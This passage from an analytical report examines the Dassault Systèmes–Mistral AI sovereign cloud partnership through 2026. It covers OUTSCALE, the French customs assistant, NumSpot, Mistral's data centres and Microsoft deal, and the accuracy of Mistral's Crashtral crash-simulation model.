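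The executives' statements support the narrower conclusion that a company with valuable designs has good reason to store them with a host that foreign courts cannot easily compel and that the company can leave without great expense. But at the hearing Miltin cited no case of a foreign government using a cloud provider to obtain a manufacturer's designs, so a buyer still has to judge how likely that is and how much to pay to prevent it.

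### Charlès leaves the company

Charlès resigned as executive chairman and board member on 21 February 2026, with immediate effect. Dassault Systèmes (2026) cited "personal reasons" and made Daloz chairman as well as chief executive. In his statement, Charlès called himself "a product and technology leader" at heart and offered to help the company speed up adoption of 3D UNIV+RSES. He did not mention Mistral or OUTSCALE.

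Charlès stayed on as an employee in research and development, as "chief architect". In the alumni interview that July, he said he increasingly saw himself as a mentor, "a little like Robert De Niro in *The Intern*", a film about a retired executive who returns to work as a trainee. On 28 August, *Bernard Charlès quitte définitivement Dassault Systèmes* (Mestayer, 2026) reported that Éric Trappier, the head of the Dassault group, had decided to end this arrangement with the agreement of the Dassault family, which controls the software company. A person close to the family told Mestayer that Daloz had made a mistake in keeping Charlès, the former chairman, beside him as an employee. A company spokeswoman confirmed that Charlès would give up all his roles at the end of September and retire.

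## How the deal was judged and how it fared, November 2025 to December 2026

Most coverage of the November 2025 announcement repeated Dassault Systèmes' press release. No named cloud or industrial-software analyst appears to have assessed the deal. Two commentaries went a little further, but neither contains much evidence.

The more enthusiastic commentary, Market Analysis' *Dassault Systèmes & Mistral AI* (2025), came out on the day of the announcement. It argued that data-protection and cybersecurity rules had kept aerospace, healthcare and defence companies from using ChatGPT Enterprise or Gemini in production, even if they had tried them privately. A ready-made assistant on a French cloud would remove that obstacle, it said, and AI Studio would supply parts that developers usually have to assemble from several vendors. It predicted that the deal would come to be seen as part of the blueprint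 for "European AI stacks", alongside the work of OVH, Thales and SAP.

The point about regulated customers is reasonable, but the article is unsigned, cites no data or interviews, and repeats the company's claim about the highest European certification. The website also sells sponsored posts, though it did not label this article as one. The writer praised the stack for avoiding the large American and Chinese cloud providers but did not ask who makes the chips. The writer also conceded that for now this was "just one more partnership announcement".

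The other commentary was written for shareholders. Simply Wall St's *Did Dassault’s Expanded Mistral AI Sovereign Cloud Partnership Just Shift Dassault Systèmes’ Investment Narrative?* called the combination of Mistral's tools and OUTSCALE's certification a "differentiated offering" for organisations that need strict control over their data.

Investors judged Dassault Systèmes as a whole harshly. In early 2026 the shares fell 21% after the company reported lower software revenue. Outlook Business' *French Software Maker Dassault Systèmes Shares Plunge 21%* called this the sharpest fall in over two decades and attributed it partly to fears that AI would disrupt software companies. In November, BFM Bourse's *L'éditeur de logiciels Dassault Systèmes a perdu plus de la moitié* reported that the company had lost more than half its market value in five years and that its AI plan had not impressed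 investors. Investors were reacting to the company's results and strategy, so their reactions are weak evidence about the Mistral deal.

### The customs assistant

The French customs service is the clearest example of a customer. On 1 May 2026, a new customs code with 1,200 articles replaced the 1948 code, which had 500. The service wanted an assistant that officers could question in ordinary language on their phones, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les douanes lancent un assistant IA avec Mistral et Outscale*. Éric Laurent, who heads the service's IT support office, described two modes, one for precise questions with precise answers and another for more open questions.

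This task is harder than it looks because the training data of a language model trained before May 2026 would contain much more about the old code than the new one, so the assistant presumably relies on retrieval from the new text. An officer who got a fluent answer based on the 1948 text would be worse off than one who got no answer.

Customs turned to Mistral's development platform on OUTSCALE in June 2025, the month it was announced, with help from the French IT services company Sopra Steria. Unlike the other environments customs had tested, OUTSCALE could allocate a GPU configuration to the project and had the SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification.

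Laurent put security first among the requirements, because the service handles confidential internal data. The customs code is public, but an officer's question about a suspicious shipment, for example, could reveal an investigation. Sovereignty came second, which for Laurent meant being able to change supplier quickly and keep control of the system in-house, ideally with French companies or companies that host data in France. This fairly modest definition is compatible with American chips. One of the two features that won OUTSCALE the work was access to GPUs, all of which come from Nvidia.

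Customs planned to give the assistant to 17,800 of its roughly 18,500 staff within a few months. That figure doesn't show how many officers use the assistant or how often its answers are correct. Laurent was speaking at OUTSCALE's own customer event on 9 June, less than six weeks after the new code took effect, and suppliers usually invite satisfied customers to such events. Still, a public body compared several environments and chose this one largely for the reasons the partners advertise.

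### AI Factories

OUTSCALE opened its AI Factories to outside customers at the same event, arguing that an ordinary rented cloud cannot serve AI adequately because large models require dedicated machines. Dassault Systèmes originally built the AI Factories for its own software and has deployed them on three continents. It uses them to build what it calls "Industry World Models", which combine AI with its virtual twins. OUTSCALE did not mention Mistral in the announcement.

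OUTSCALE based its claim of sovereignty partly on "data non-persistence", meaning the system does not keep customers' data. This leaves less for anyone to seize later, but it does not change who can access the machines while they are running. The company also promised that customers could scale up on "global resources". A customer that needs SecNumCloud protection would therefore want a contract that keeps its work in the qualified French region. OUTSCALE did not commit to seeking qualification for the AI Factories.

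The announcement contained no revenue figure and named no paying customer for the AI Factories. The 390,000 customers it mentioned are those of the whole Dassault Systèmes group. OUTSCALE also agreed to support health start-ups at PariSanté Campus, a digital health centre in Paris, but the support includes cloud credits, so more users there would not necessarily bring in much money. Without sales figures for the Mistral products, an outsider cannot tell whether they bring OUTSCALE significant revenue or remain a small addition to its catalogue.

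### NumSpot and the question of exclusivity

On 15 September 2026 Mistral launched a managed AI service with NumSpot, the French cloud company that Dassault Systèmes founded with Banque des Territoires, Bouygues Telecom and Docaposte. In a managed service, the provider runs the platform for the customer. LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026) described the intended customers as public bodies and regulated organisations, the same groups that OUTSCALE targets.

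The NumSpot launch shows that OUTSCALE has no exclusive right to offer Mistral's products on a French sovereign cloud. That weakens OUTSCALE's claim to a distinctive product, but it strengthens the case for sovereign AI in general, because customers gain a second supplier. *Mistral et Numspot s'allient pour une intelligence artificielle* (Boero, 2026) reports that NumSpot and Mistral have also begun SecNumCloud qualification for the managed service itself. If they succeed, ANSSI will have examined the AI platform as well as the infrastructure, whereas OUTSCALE's 2023 qualification did not cover an AI platform.

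NumSpot has built its platform on OUTSCALE's infrastructure, so the two suppliers are less separate than they appear. Dassault Systèmes can earn money from NumSpot's success both as a shareholder and as a host. An OUTSCALE failure might also take down NumSpot, so a ministry that bought from NumSpot as a fallback would need to know where the Mistral service physically runs before counting it as a backup.

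Mistral has never presented OUTSCALE as its only outlet. The company wrote in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments, and that it would keep selling through partners. A wide choice of hosts is arguably better for customers than exclusivity, since they can switch without giving up the model.

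### Mistral's own data centres and Microsoft

Mistral is also becoming a host itself. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion, which it described as the largest equity funding round by a European technology company, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d’euros pour étendre sa «couche d’IA souveraine»* (2026). *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026), from the small independent news site La Clé Publique, reports that in March the company borrowed $830 million from seven banks to buy 13,800 Nvidia GPUs for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. The article adds that Mistral has secured 96 megawatts of capacity at Fouju, south-east of the city, which should open in early 2028 and could grow to 200 megawatts.

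Microsoft agreed in July to use part of Mistral's European capacity, in a deal worth several billion dollars that will add thousands more Nvidia GPUs. The deal makes Mistral's expansion partly dependent on an American buyer, and Microsoft will occupy capacity that European companies might otherwise have used. It does not give Microsoft access to the files of OUTSCALE's customers, which are on different machines. La Clé Publique still makes a good case for the deal. European infrastructure projects often lack a large customer before construction, and Microsoft is one. The article argues that a country can be sovereign without making every transistor, as long as it keeps enough capacity and enough alternatives to have a choice.

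Mistral says customers should control which models they use, where they run them and how much computing they can count on. It is asking European companies to commit to buying capacity for several years, so that it can build up to one gigawatt by 2030 without relying on a single buyer. Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and Rodolphe Saadé, head of the shipping group CMA CGM, endorsed the plan. Mistral also decided to host other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running a Chinese model on European machines does not by itself send data to China, but the choice suggests that Mistral cares more about who operates a system than about where each part comes from.

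OUTSCALE's more immediate problem is competition. A manufacturer that wants Mistral's models on European soil can now rent them directly from Mistral, with guaranteed service levels. OUTSCALE still has the SecNumCloud qualification, and some customers will pay for it because Mistral's terms let them keep inference in Europe but allow "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors outside the chosen region. To qualify a service of its own, Mistral would also have to meet ANSSI's limits on non-EU shareholders, and Samsung Electronics was among the main investors in the September round.

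### Nvidia and Shanghai

Both partners now depend on Nvidia, so a customer worried about the supply of American chips gains nothing by moving from OUTSCALE to Mistral. This weakens the claim to a sovereign AI stack more than the Microsoft deal does. OUTSCALE answers that it combines GPUs with its own cloud services and a secure environment, so customers can use AI "without compromise on sovereignty". That is fair about control over data, but not about the supply of chips.

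Dassault Systèmes also plans to open its first Asian AI Factory in Shanghai in 2027, according to La Lettre's *Dassault Systèmes secretly readies to enter China's industrial AI market* (2026). The company reportedly hopes that OUTSCALE's sovereign cloud and the partnership with Nvidia will attract Chinese manufacturers worried about industrial espionage.

A separate installation in China would not expose a French aircraft maker's drawings, as long as Chinese staff and systems had no access to the French region. But Miltin had named China in his warning about foreign access laws, and a business in Shanghai would give Chinese authorities a local company to pressure. The plan also reverses the company's usual argument, because OUTSCALE is a foreign cloud to a Chinese manufacturer. Dassault Systèmes would have to persuade that manufacturer that good technical separation matters more than the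 owner's nationality, which is close to what American cloud companies tell Europeans. US export controls on chips could also cause trouble. In its June announcement, OUTSCALE said that AI Factories on several continents can ensure confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and sovereignty, but it did not explain how it separates the sites.

### Mistral Crash Dynamics

On 3 December 2026 Mistral unveiled Mistral Crash Dynamics, nicknamed Crashtral, an AI model that predicts in seconds how a car deforms in a frontal crash. It competes with Dassault Systèmes' SIMULIA brand, which sells software that the company says "tests physical behaviors like crash, fluid flow and stress". BMW made SIMULIA's Abaqus program its exclusive tool for crash simulation in 2004, according to Dassault Systèmes' *Leading German Automaker Selects SIMULIA Solutions for Passive Safety*.

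Abaqus uses finite element analysis. The engineer divides the car into a mesh of millions of small pieces, called elements, joined at points called nodes. For every node, the program adds up the forces *F* from the neighbouring elements and any contact, and divides by the node's mass *m* to get its acceleration, *a = F/m*. It then moves time forward by a small step Δ*t*, changes the node's velocity by *a*Δ*t* and its position by velocity times Δ*t*, and repeats the calculation. In the usual method for crashes, the step has to be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element. For a 5-millimetre steel element that is about a millionth of a second, so a crash lasting a tenth of a second takes around 100,000 steps. A full-vehicle run takes hours on hundreds or thousands of processor cores, and the most detailed take up to 24 hours, according to Mistral.

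Mistral trained Crashtral to predict the results of a crash simulation without solving these equations. The model learned how a given structure tends to deform from 40,000 finished simulations of eight vehicle designs. It groups the mesh into a few thousand tokens, the units a language model uses for pieces of text. Each token represents a part, a patch of neighbouring elements or a joint such as a weld. The model calculates how the tokens affect one another across the whole car, then predicts the displacement of every node and the stress and strain in every element.

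Crashtral's speed in use therefore depends on extensive simulation beforehand. Qué!'s *Mistral entrena 'Crashtral' con 55.049 choques virtuales* (2026) puts the full dataset, from which Mistral drew the 40,000 training runs, at 55,049 simulated crashes and 12 million hours of processor time, or about 218 hours per crash. *CarCrashNet* (Elrefaie, 2026), a public benchmark introduced in May because the field had no comparable open and validated test, has only 825 full-vehicle simulations.

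### How accurate is it?

Mistral compared its model with other learned models on 873 pickup-truck crashes. Schock (2026), in *Mistral Crashtral*, gives the average errors:

| Quantity | Crashtral | Next-best model |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant load criterion (how hard the deceleration is on the people inside) | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Peak deceleration over 5 milliseconds | 5.65% | 7.37% |
| Change in velocity | 0.36% | 0.45% |

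Peak deceleration is by far the weakest result, as the mathematics would suggest. Acceleration is the rate of change of the rate of change of position, so small, rapid errors in position become large errors in acceleration. If a predicted point wobbles by a tenth of a millimetre 100 times a second, its position is almost perfect, but its acceleration is wrong by up to about 4 g. An earlier study, *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025), had the same problem. Its model predicted displacement closely throughout the crash, but velocity less well and acceleration worse still, probably because the researchers had trained it only to match displacement.

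Mistral also tested how well the model adapts. For a truck that was not in its training data, the model needed 44 new simulations to reach the target accuracy, while the best model trained on a single vehicle needed 108. On meshes ten times finer than those in its training data, it reached an error of about 3% with 18 times fewer simulations than a model trained from scratch, according to *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds* (Faisal, 2026).

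These are good results for frontal impacts against a rigid barrier, the only kind of crash the model covers so far. "Accurate" here means close to a finite element simulation, so if the simulation mispredicts how a weld breaks, a model trained on it probably will too. In *Mistral brings transformer scaling to crash physics*, a post on a personal blog, O'Shei (2026) points out that learned models in engineering often fail on shapes unlike those in their training data, and suggests unusual crumple zones and new composite materials as the real test. The truck result is encouraging, but eight vehicle designs is a small sample of what carmakers might invent.

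### The threat to SIMULIA

BFM Bourse's *Le nouveau modèle de simulation de crash automobile de Mistral IA* asked whether Mistral's car crash simulation model could seriously threaten Dassault Systèmes and SIMULIA. O'Shei and Schock discussed the model's accuracy, but neither is an industrial software market analyst, and they did not consider SIMULIA's sales.

In the short term, the model is more a complement to full simulations than a replacement for them. Mistral presents it as a way to screen many designs early, with full simulations and physical tests reserved for the best ones. The model learns from finite element results, and carmakers will need such results to adapt it to each new vehicle. It is still an early preview and cannot replace the tests that certify a car as safe.

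But a carmaker that screens a thousand variants with Crashtral and simulates only the best fifty will run its simulation software much less often. If it pays by use, the supplier loses revenue even though the software remains indispensable. Johannes Brandstetter, Mistral's vice president of AI for engineering, said carmakers could cut development from three years to two (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*). He also estimated that crash simulation takes up about 30% of that time, which is less than eleven months. Saving a full year would therefore require eliminating crash simulation entirely and speeding up other work as well.

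Dassault Systèmes should worry more about the customers involved than about the accuracy figures. BMW once made Abaqus its only crash tool. It is now developing a crash-analysis model with Mistral using a petabyte of simulation data, Auffray reported in *Sur l'IA industrielle, BMW repense l'analyse des crash tests*. Stellantis is testing Crashtral on its own crash data. Mistral bought Emmi AI, an Austrian company specialising in AI for physics, in May 2026, and it claims five of Europe's ten largest industrial companies as engineering partners.

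Like Dassault Systèmes, Mistral promises these customers AI that understands their products and protects their intellectual property. It plans to release the model's weights in January 2027, after which carmakers will be able to run and retrain the model on their own computers without sending designs to OUTSCALE or anyone else. In the 2024 agreement, Dassault Systèmes spoke of combining Mistral's language models with its own scientific simulation. Two and a half years later, Mistral is building simulation models itself, while Dassault Systèmes builds its industrial world models with Nvidia.
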